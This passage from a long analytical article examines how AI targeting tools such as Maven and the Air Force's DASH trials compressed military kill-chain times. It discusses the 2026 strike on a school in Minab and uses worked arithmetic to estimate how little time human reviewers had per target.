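There may also have been a last chance to notice the mistake during the attack. Baykan Atalay (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says the missiles hit the school twice, 40 minutes apart. This would fit the times in the Washington Post, where an Iranian governor put the strike at about 10:45 and a father who arrived at about 11:20 was waiting outside the door when a missile hit. If both accounts are right, somebody assessing the first hit had 40 minutes to see what it had struck. The second missile may already have been in the air by then, and no public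 account describes such an assessment.

### Lack of time or a bad record?

One explanation for the strike is that the rush to start the war left no time to verify the targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In July, CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged some records as years out of date and in need of rechecking, but that commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly (relayed in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the three sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving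 strike that hit Iranian school*.

Analysts had started to update the records before the war but didn't finish. They began with mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat, and left fixed sites for later. That order made sense for avoiding missed launchers or lost aircraft, but it was poor for protecting civilians, because part of a fixed site can become a school while its coordinates stay the same.

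The other explanation is that the mistake came from an old database and had little to do with speed or AI. Albergotti argued this in March, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In his account, human analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school that a simple internet search might have turned up. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had only the outdated information, they would have had little reason to doubt it, and spending longer on the same record wouldn't have helped. The record had also gone uncorrected for years, when there was no rush.

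The two explanations are compatible. Speed didn't cause the false description in the database, but it seems to have removed a chance to correct it. The alerts are the most important evidence. If CNN's sources are right, the system had alerted commanders that such records needed checking, so they weren't simply misled by a record that looked sound.

Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a site's record with a current satellite picture. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The half hour and the 50 analysts are invented figures, the full list was longer than 1,000, and the analysts had other work, so the delay would probably have been days or weeks. The shortage of time came from the date set for the attack and the number of people assigned to checking. Software that prepares a list in minutes can make such a shortage worse, because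 the list can grow much faster than analysts can check its records.

Under Hegseth, the Pentagon also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Nobody from Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed this partly on the cuts and partly on a decision to leave the team out of the planning, so more time alone wouldn't have led to a review. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

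### Maven's part in the strike

Albergotti concluded that the early suspicion of AI had been wrong. But six months later, officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It isn't known why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

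This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the alerts did appear. The accounts may describe different programs. Straight Arrow News says the outdated intelligence came from two Pentagon databases, one meant to replace the other. People working in Maven may never have seen warnings attached to records in those databases, or they may have seen them and assumed someone else had dealt with them.

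After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven wasn't making this check in February, and that software could have helped prevent the strike.

A person or an older program had put the school in the database long before Claude existed, and no public evidence shows that Claude recommended it. The officials' account is closer to automation bias than to a machine picking the school, since some staff apparently left a check to the software.

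### The unpublished investigation and the September hearing

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March 2026. By September it had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in mid-October, Pentagon officials were planning to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Until the report comes out, almost everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, who may want to shift blame from their own office to another, or from people to software.

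Admiral Cooper told Congress that the school stood on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, according to Baykan Atalay. The satellite images don't rule out an active base next door, but experts told the Washington Post that a school doesn't become a lawful target by being next to a base, or even inside it.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another that day in the town of Lamerd were war crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. The duty to verify applies regardless of who or what made the mistake. Marta Bo, a legal researcher, argues in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026)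 that if staff used software, failing to set it up to work with recent data would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

Within two weeks of the strike, Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth, in a letter quoted by Common Dreams, whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. On 16 September, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

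The Minab strike supports that warning, whichever explanation of it is right. US procedure requires people to review and approve every target, and one of the Washington Post's sources said the building had been an approved target. No one has said publicly who approved it, when, or how long that person looked at the record.

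## Finding which steps became shorter

A force can shorten its sensor-to-shooter time by buying a better data link or by dropping a legal review, and the total could fall by the same amount either way. To tell which happened, we have to split the total into steps and look for evidence on each one.

### Splitting the total

The table splits an invented 20-minute chain into eight steps. The clock starts when a drone begins filming and stops at the order to fire.

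| Step | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Filming until something stands out | 1 min | 10 sec |
| Data gathering | Collecting other pictures, intercepts and old reports | 8 min | 15 sec |
| Identification | Deciding what the object is | 30 sec | 30 sec |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Deciding whether a strike would be lawful and whom it might hurt | 1 min | 1 min |
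| Weapon pairing | Finding a suitable weapon within reach | 4 min | 15 sec |
| Approval | Deciding whether to strike | 30 sec | 30 sec |
| Transmission | Getting the data and the order to the crew | 5 min | 20 sec |
| Weapon flight | From firing to impact | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Total** | | **20 min** | **3 min** |

Real chains are harder to split because the steps overlap. Suppose an analyst takes five minutes to identify a truck while a colleague takes four to find a weapon. Software that finds the weapon in ten seconds saves the colleague nearly four minutes of work, but the chain still takes five minutes.

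Another problem is that computer logs may count time spent in a queue as review time. If a case waits eight minutes for a lawyer who then reads it for one minute, the log may show a nine-minute legal review. Hiring a second lawyer could remove the wait and cut the logged time to one minute, even though the reading would still take one minute. Someone who saw only the log might conclude that the army's lawyers were spending almost 90 percent less time reviewing each case.

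### Why review comes under pressure next

In the invented chain, a person judges the target during identification, legal and civilian-harm review, and approval. Together these steps take two minutes, both before and after the change. The other steps fall from 18 minutes to one, so the whole chain falls from 20 minutes to three. Human judgment therefore rises from 10 percent of the total time to 67 percent.

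Shortening the review now saves a commander a larger share of the total time. Halving it would have saved one minute out of 20 in the old chain, but it saves one minute out of three in the new one. No other step in the new chain can be shortened by that much.

If review takes as long as before, it limits how much faster the whole chain can become (Amdahl's law). Even if every other step took no time, this chain would still need two minutes, so it could become at most ten times faster. With five minutes of review in a 20-minute chain, the limit would be four times faster. A speedup beyond this limit means that people reviewed faster or that some of the review now happens outside the timed period.

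The 20-second chain that the Army reported from Yuma is too short to include a two-minute review. The earlier 20-minute chain may never have included one either, so the Army didn't necessarily cut a review.

Commanders won't always be under pressure to shorten review. If a launcher usually stays in place for ten minutes, cutting a three-minute chain to two gains very little, so a commander could leave the review alone. But commanders may also want the extra speed to strike more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that forces currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This is an opinion about the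 war in Iran, unsupported by any review times.

### A ledger of the four cases

The ledger below divides the cases from Yuma, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran into the same eight steps. "Timed" means a source gives a duration for the step, even if only an official's estimate. "Described as faster" means a source says the step became quicker, or describes a change that must have made it quicker, but gives no duration. An arrow separates an old time from a new one.

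| Step | Yuma, 2020 | Ukraine | Gaza | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Data gathering | Described as faster | Described as faster | Timed: a week → 30 min for one kind of image search | Described as faster |
| Identification | Described as faster | Described as faster | Timed: 20 sec for one check, no earlier time | Described as faster |
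| Legal and civilian-harm review | No evidence | No evidence | Described as faster | No evidence |
| Weapon pairing | Described as faster | Described as faster | Timed: hours → minutes for planning air raids, before the war | Described as faster |
| Approval | No evidence | No evidence | Timed: "a few more minutes" to review a raid plan, no earlier time | No evidence |
| Transmission | Described as faster | Timed: hours or days → 15 min at best, for satellite images | No evidence | Timed: 20–30 min → 2–3 sec, for warnings to aircrews |
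| Weapon flight | No evidence | Timed: 3 min at best for a small attack drone, no earlier time | No evidence | No evidence |

Nobody seems to have published both an old and a new time for any step in which a person judges the target. The four pairs of old and new times are for searching images, planning raids and sending data. Claims that people lost time for judgement, and claims that they didn't, therefore rest on weaker evidence than measurements.

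The Gaza entry for legal and civilian-harm review is debatable because it rests only on the officers' account of a fixed limit on civilian deaths. The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team aren't evidence that review became faster in Iran, since a smaller team may review fewer targets, take longer over each or skip review entirely.

The largest reduction in the table is in the time taken to warn aircrews about threats, not to choose targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time to get intelligence about Iranian threats into US cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, at least a 400-fold improvement. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) presents this as a way of keeping crews safe. Learning sooner about a missile battery doesn't leave a pilot less time to judge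 a target, but "from 30 minutes to two seconds" could easily be mistaken for a targeting time if quoted without its context.

Admiral Cooper's "seconds" probably refer to searching and sorting, so they fit best under data gathering. In Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Craig Jones, who studies how militaries select their targets, said the software was also automating targeting decisions that people used to make. He may be right, because ranking targets or weapons is partly a judgement about what matters. But he gave no times for separate steps either.

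### What Ukraine's defence ministry claims for each step

The Ukrainian defence ministry's *What is the kill chain* explains where AI helps at each step. The ministry says that coordinating fire by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, from an observer detecting a target to the guns opening fire. It says AI shortens each step but doesn't replace any.

The ministry says every step gets faster, but it names no use of AI in engage or assess. For the other four, automatic recognition speeds up find and fix, continuous video analysis helps with track, and software that ranks priorities helps staff choose a weapon in the target step. The ministry gives no new total time to compare with the 15 to 20 minutes.

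The only quantified saving is in searching images and video for signs of the enemy, where AI can save analysts up to 90 percent of their time. This is a best case, and it measures only analysts' work on that task. If the task took five minutes of a 20-minute chain, a 90 percent saving would cut the whole chain to 15.5 minutes, a reduction of less than a quarter.

The ministry says the technology "accelerates" the assessment of a target but leaves the final decision to a person. It limits how much a system may do on its own according to how serious a mistake could be. These statements don't specify how long the person has to decide. The ministry also calls the time from detection to engagement the main measure of effectiveness on the battlefield, which gives units a reason to shorten every step, including the human decision.

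### "97 percent of the time"

The strongest claim that software saved time without reducing human judgement comes from Drew Cukor, the founder of Project Maven. He estimated that staff used to spend "like 3 percent of our time" analysing data and the other 97 percent gathering it. If he is right, software could remove almost all the work without reducing the analysis.

CSIS quotes him as evidence of the problem Maven was meant to solve. His figure is an expert's recollection, and "like 3 percent" sounds like it means "very little". He didn't say which staff he meant, in which years, or how anyone had recorded their hours. He also has a reason to remember the old way as wasteful, since he built the replacement.

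Good evidence supports the general point, including Cameron Stanley's account of the eight or nine systems that Maven replaced. Some of the information analysts used came as printouts from terminals in different places. But none of this evidence supports a figure of 97 percent over, say, 80 percent.

The estimate describes how staff divided their time before the software arrived, so it can't show that they kept the 3 percent for analysing intelligence afterwards. The 3 percent also might not include legal review or the commander's approval, which are part of human judgement too.

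An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, which CSIS also quotes, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell, which had more than 2,000. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Maven didn't shorten analysis. If analysis was 3 percent of the work, as Cukor estimated, it would have taken the equivalent of 60 of those 2,000 people. If 20 people now do everything, they can't be spending as much time on analysis as before, even if the software gathers all the data. But matching a wartime cell's performance in an exercise may not involve the same work, and the larger cell probably had other duties.

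The second claim comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* broadcast his remarks.

Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old work took at least 52 hours per target and the new work took 2.4 minutes, or five minutes if the person worked 12 hours a day for all 14 days. Removing 97 percent of 52 hours would still leave more than an hour and a half. So if Cukor's split applied to this planning, almost all the analysis was also eliminated, or someone else did it.

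Sankar's figures deserve little weight because many of the targets came from databases that other people had filled over decades, and the two weeks don't include that work. Still, a supporter of Maven can't use both men's figures to show that analysts had as much time as before.

In an interview after the Minab strike, Cukor asked, "Where does the human belong in this process?" He expected a review of that question (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*).

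### The Air Force times people against software

The most useful public tests of a single step are the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each trial focuses on one. Software teams get about two weeks in a Las Vegas office to write a tool to help with that decision, and military staff then work through simulated battles with and without the tool.

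The Air Force said that in DASH-1, one of three trials in the 2025 series, AI sped up the work sevenfold without making more mistakes than people did. According to Executive Gov, staff first played a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, so some of the speedup could come from practice.

**DASH-2**, in July 2025, tested the choice of weapon for a target the staff had already identified. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, explained that choosing by hand is slow because a strike may need one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The staff had to find an available combination and consider the weather and the risk to civilians. The software gave them a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

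Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such errors take more expertise to catch.

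Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, gave other figures for the same event, saying the software was 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, with about the same error rate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and he said a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 percent. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) also quotes an airman who said the process took about ten minutes without the software. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports only that recommendations took less than ten seconds.

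The two officers' remarks about mistakes can both be true, because people make unworkable plans too. The speeds they gave are harder to reconcile, because 16 minutes made 16 times shorter is one minute, not eight seconds. Nobody has explained the difference, but Colonel Ohlund may have averaged the results of several tools or included the time people spent using them.

In **DASH-3**, in September 2025, staff from the United States, Canada and Britain had the broader task of writing complete courses of action, for example for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met that standard, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel Ohlund described the tools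 as "up to 90% faster".

The comparison was unusually hard on the human planners, so the result may not mean that software now plans better than officers do. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave the people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and the people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure.

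The best tool's time doesn't include the work its developers did beforehand to clean up the data, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

The DASH-3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Major General Claude's example of a subtle mistake in DASH-2 was choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The 97 percent may therefore be high partly because DASH-3 gave the software fewer chances to make that kind of mistake. Colonel Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

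### Why "400 times" and "90 percent" differ

Much of the gap between Colonel Ohlund's "90 percent" and the 400-fold improvement reported from DASH-2 comes from how people calculated the two figures.

Breaking Defense calculated the 400-fold difference from the time per plan, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the software. But an officer waiting for options cares more about when the full set arrives. People took 16 minutes to write three plans and the software took eight seconds to write ten, so the software delivered its set 120 times faster. The remaining factor of about 3.3 comes from the larger number of plans the software wrote.

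The table puts the results on the same two scales.

| Result | People | Software | Times faster | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, per plan | 320 sec | 0.8 sec | 400 | 99.75% |
| DASH-2, until the set was ready | 16 min | 8 sec | 120 | 99.2% |
| DASH-3, from the stated times | 19 min | Under 1 min | More than 19 | More than 94% |
| DASH-3, from "90% faster" | 19 min | 1.9 min | 10 | 90% |

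When the percentage of time saved is close to 100, a small increase in it means a large increase in speed. A task becomes ten times faster if it takes 90 percent less time, and a hundred times faster if it takes 99 percent less. The figure in the last row is based on reading "90% faster" as taking 90 percent less time. Literally, the phrase could mean working at 1.9 times the old speed, in which case the task would take ten minutes.

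The two DASH-3 rows describe the same trial but are inconsistent. Going from 19 minutes to less than one saves more than 94 percent, so "up to 90 percent" is too low. The percentage may be based on different runs from the typical 19 minutes. The trials also set different tasks for different tools, so comparing them doesn't show that software became slower between July and September.

### Writing plans and choosing one

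None of these figures includes the time an officer needs to choose a plan. The eight seconds end when ten plans appear on a screen, before anyone has read them.

People do some of the judging of plans while writing them. A planner who spends five minutes fitting aircraft to a target may notice that the sensor won't work through cloud, or that the route crosses a town. An officer who receives ten finished plans has to find such problems by reading them. Moving the writing to software can therefore remove some human judgement, even if the officer still makes the final choice.

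Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each plan, whether people or software wrote it. If people write three plans, writing and checking them takes 19 minutes. If software writes ten, the whole process takes about ten minutes, which is less than twice as fast. If the officer checks only the software's top three, it takes just over three minutes, but the officer is then trusting the software's ranking.

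More plans make that trust harder to avoid. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, reading all 300 would take 50 minutes, so in practice officers will look at the first few and miss any good option far down the list.

Even at the best accuracy in DASH-3, plans still need checking. If 97 percent of plans are viable and the mistakes are independent, about a quarter of sets of ten will contain at least one plan that won't work. A plan can also be "viable and tactically valid" but unlawful. The published results don't show whether the evaluators counted the risk to civilians, which staff are supposed to consider when they choose a weapon.

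The trial results also cover only the writing of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan that a unit can carry out. The Air Force published the percentages of plans that were viable, so it must have had someone judge them, but it hasn't said how long that took. That time would give a first estimate of how long an officer needs to check such a plan properly.

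### The 2026 trials and the missing workload data

In a May 2026 trial called MASH (Multi-DASH), the Air Force tested three software functions together for the first time. One company's tool identified and categorised what the sensors had found, a second company's tool matched it with available forces, and a third company's tool then wrote courses of action.

According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, he said, the team completed five or six in that time (roughly ten minutes each).

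His figure may be more realistic than the 400, because it covers people completing taskings with the software's help. The gain is also much smaller, as we would expect from the arithmetic when the total includes people's own work. But the figure is one participant's account, and a week of practice could explain some of the improvement. Colonel Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed a significant acceleration.

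Captain Sochia's team seems to have used the saved time to do more taskings, though it could have spent the same hour examining one or two more thoroughly. To know which happens in practice, we would need to know how busy the operators were and what they were looking at.

Air Force researchers recorded operators' performance and workload as early as DASH-2. The official account of that trial concludes that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people "at the center of the process", but gives no workload figures. A photograph the U.S. Air Force published with *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists analysing workload data at another DASH trial on 22 July 2026.

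Edwards (2026) reported on that trial in September, in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, when it was still the latest in the series. In the trial's scenario, the rules of engagement changed during the fighting, so the staff had to reconsider what they were allowed to attack. Elizabeth Frost, who led the research laboratory's part in the trial, said that a well-designed team of people and software can "effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources".

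Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes her but gives no time or workload score. The laboratory's software assessed every run in real time, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to developers and operators. The Air Force therefore probably has the before-and-after times that are missing from the public record, at least for a simulated battle.

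## Estimating human review time per decision

Armed forces rarely publish how long their people spend looking at a target, but outsiders can sometimes calculate an average from other figures:

**Average review time = number of reviewers × hours each spends reviewing ÷ number of targets reviewed**

If three officers each spend six hours of a shift reviewing targets and together complete 90, they spend 18 hours in total, or an average of 12 minutes per target.

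If one officer examines each target, that officer has an average of 12 minutes for it. If two officers examine every target, the 12 minutes are their combined working time, so each has an average of six. The formula doesn't measure elapsed time, which could be six minutes if both officers examine the target at once, or last until the next morning if the target waits overnight for the second officer.

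An older experiment shows how much person-time and elapsed time can differ. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) compares plans that US Army officers wrote by hand with plans from a program called CADET. Experienced observers estimated that a team of four or five officers typically needed three to four hours for such a plan, or about 16 person-hours. CADET ran for less than two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing the result, for a total of about 0.4 person-hours. Person-time fell by a factor of 40, but elapsed time by a factor of only about ten. Nine judges gave both sets of plans similar grades. Because the officer was reviewing plans, his 20 minutes can't be used as an estimate of how long someone needs to approve a target.

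Most of the formula's inputs are usually secret, so people who do the calculation tend to substitute whatever information is public.

| Input | Usual substitute | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | Size of the whole staff | Too long |
| Hours each spends reviewing | Length of the shift | Too long |
| Number of targets reviewed | Number of targets struck | Too long, because it leaves out the targets people rejected |
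| Number of reviewers per target | One | Person-time looks like one person's review |
| When the review took place | The day of the strikes | Too short for targets that staff examined earlier |

Several counts of targets in Gaza and Iran are public, but the number of reviewers and the hours they worked are not. Anyone who calculates a review time for those wars has to assume both.

### Thirty targets an hour, then eighty

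A US targeting officer estimated getting through 80 targets an hour with the Maven Smart System and 30 without it, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for human review. For one reviewer working one hour, the formula gives an average of 45 seconds per target with the software and 120 seconds without it.

The estimate appeared in a February 2024 Bloomberg feature. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* reproduces the feature's opening, which describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, a US Army base in North Carolina. A program picked a decommissioned tank out of satellite pictures, soldiers confirmed its choice, and a rocket launcher destroyed the tank. On a training range like this, soldiers don't have to check whether civilians live near the target. The two rates are one officer's estimate from this exercise setting, and there is no sign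 that anyone measured them.

Both times are upper limits on the average review, because the hour also includes opening each record and passing the result on. We don't know how long those tasks took, so we can't tell whether the officer spent less time judging each target. If they took 90 of the old 120 seconds and take 10 of the new 45, the time for judging grew from 30 seconds to 35. If they took only 30 of the old 120 seconds and take the same 10 now, it shrank from 90 seconds to 35.

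People who work with such software often describe the first possibility. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing rigour. In a news story from AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, Major Justin Briggs, the chief of a targeting team, said that tools built by a sergeant automated the tedious parts of the job so that the team could concentrate on in-depth analysis. Neither source gives review times from before or after the software was introduced.

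Katrina Manson's account of an officer clicking "accept" again and again, however, suggests that at least some of the 45-second decisions consisted of confirming a label, which is quicker than deciding whether to attack. He may be the officer who gave the estimate. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) also cites Manson's account.

The officer's 80 an hour is also a maximum rate, and officers only have to work that fast when enough targets are waiting. If 30 targets arrive an hour, an officer with Maven can still spend two minutes on each, and can use more of that time to study the picture itself.

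The same corps' work for Ukraine in 2022 gives an idea of how many cases a real war produced. According to Kraus, the corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed their approximate locations to the Ukrainians. On some days it passed on 70, and on the record day 267. One officer could have handled the record day in three hours and 20 minutes at 80 an hour, or in about nine hours at the old rate of 30. Unless the targets came in bursts, nobody had to decide in 45 seconds just to keep up with the number. The comparison is rough, because the Americans were only passing on information, and the count leaves out any candidates they rejected.

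### A thousand decisions an hour

The corps also had a much more ambitious goal. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in an hour. By her explanation, these include decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them.

That meaning changed in the press. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) says the goal is for a team of 20 or fewer to "identify and strike" 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a single team could strike as many targets in an hour as US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. A Defense News headline dated a day later, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024), is closer to Probasco's description. Army Times uses the same headline but describes the goal as helping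 "a commander" process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

Review time depends heavily on whether a team or one commander makes the decisions. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions over one hour and each person decides alone, they have 20 hours of working time between them, or 72 seconds per decision. If one commander has to make all 1,000 in that hour, the average is 3.6 seconds, which is barely enough to read a label and click.

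At 72 seconds per decision, each of the 20 people would make 50 decisions an hour, fewer than the 80 the targeting officer claimed to manage with Maven. At the officer's old rate without Maven, 20 people would make only 600 of the 1,000 decisions required each hour. A targeting cell also needs people to find weapons, clear the airspace and talk to the gun crews. If only ten of the 20 review targets, each has 36 seconds per decision.

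An average can also hide differences in the time people spend on easy and hard cases. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obvious mistakes, such as a combine harvester that the software has marked as a tank, and the staff dismiss each one in ten seconds. That takes 2.5 of their 20 hours and leaves 17.5 hours, or 10.5 minutes for each of the 100 serious candidates. But if a single commander has to approve all 100 within the same hour, the commander has only 36 seconds for each. Adding staff gives the analysts more time per target, but the commander would still need fewer cases or someone to share the authority with.

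None of these sources reports that a unit has reached the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. They also don't state what share of its decisions a unit would have to get right for them to count as "high-quality".

### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people and 2,000

The goal of 1,000 decisions came out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020 to develop and test Maven. By August 2024 the corps had held at least ten of these exercises, according to Army Times. Soldiers and software developers worked together to look for possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those that would be unlawful to attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and fire. Each exercise started with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

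The best-known result is that about 20 people matched the 2003 Iraq war's cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. According to Probasco, the older cell handled urgent targets, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco but states that Maven reduced "the time needed to accurately target by a factor of 100". That factor is the ratio of the two headcounts, 2,000 divided by 20, so it measures a reduction in people, not time. If the new cell only matched the old one's output, each target may have taken just as long to process.

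If each cell handled 40 targets in a ten-hour day, the 2,000-person cell would have spent 500 person-hours per target and the 20-person cell five. This hundredfold drop doesn't show how long anyone examined a target in either cell, because five person-hours could still include a careful review and most of the 500 probably went into other work.

Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, told an audience in 2024 that the first "digital target pass" in the exercises had taken 743 minutes and that it now took less than one. According to Army Times, in the first exercise an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. The 743 minutes therefore seem to be mostly the time it took to move data between systems, and the figure isn't a review time.

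They are also a poor baseline. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says that the corps' first test of Maven, in August 2020, "did not go especially well". If this was the test that took 743 minutes, the improvement is measured against a bad test of an early prototype, not against the way soldiers passed on targets before Maven. The two accounts may describe different tests, since Army Times dates the first exercise to late 2020.

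#### What happens to independent checks

Reducing the staff can weaken review because several people may catch a mistake that one person misses. Suppose each checker catches half of all wrong targets, regardless of what the others do. One checker would then let through 50 percent of them, three would let through 12.5 percent, and five would let through about 3 percent.

A cell of 2,000 can easily have five people check every target. A cell of 20 can also do this, but each additional check takes a larger share of its staff's time. Five checks would occupy a quarter of the staff at any moment, unless each check was short. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people have 72 seconds of person-time per decision, so three checks would leave each checker 24 seconds.

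The arithmetic works only if the checkers are independent. Five people who read the same outdated record will probably all make the same mistake, as may have happened with the school in Minab. In a small cell, the person who identified a vehicle may also review it later, and is unlikely to notice their own error. Everyone may also be looking at the same Maven screen. In 2003 the information was spread over more offices and systems, which was slow but gave people more chances to notice that two sources disagreed. But many of the 2,000 people in the 2003 cell may never have judged a target, so its advantage in checks was smaller than its advantage in people.

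There is some evidence that the small cell didn't accept everything the software suggested. Probasco reports that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed that the algorithms' accuracy had dropped. But she doesn't report how many wrong targets got through, in 2003 or with Maven, and we would need those numbers to compare the checks.

#### What the comparison leaves out

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of people. The 20 people were "in" the new cell, while the old cell "benefitted" from 2,000 staff, possibly including many who supported it from elsewhere. If so, a fair count for the new cell would also include the people outside it who supplied its intelligence.

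It would also have to include at least part of the work of developing the software. At least 21 companies took part in developing Maven for the exercises, and Probasco's team saw company engineers working next to the soldiers, teaching them to use the system and collecting complaints. Some of the work has moved from soldiers to contractors, who aren't counted among the 20.

The 2003 cell also faced a hiding enemy and civilians in the way, while the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco doesn't define the "performance" that the new cell matched, which could mean the number of targets, speed, accuracy or some combination.

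The comparison is still good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show how long a person looks at a target. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but she was studying how the Army managed to build the software and says the details of its use weren't her focus. The date is also uncertain, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the achievement in 2022 while CSIS attributes it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

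### Where the 86 seconds come from

An article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence, applies similar arithmetic to the war in Iran, arguing that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision". A day has 86,400 seconds, so the figure is correct as the average interval between strikes, but it equals the review time only under some unlikely conditions.

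The formula assumes that one reviewer works for 24 hours without a break, taking the targets one after another. It also assumes that nobody else reviews targets at the same time and that nobody looked at them before the first day of the war. As noted earlier, these assumptions don't match what happened that day.

The table varies these assumptions one at a time. Only the thousand targets and the 24 hours come from the article, and the staffing figures are invented.

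| Reviewers | Hours each spends reviewing | Person-time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 86 seconds |
| 1 | 12 | 43 seconds |
| 50 | 12 | 36 minutes |
| 50 | 112 (eight hours a day for two weeks) | 5.6 hours |

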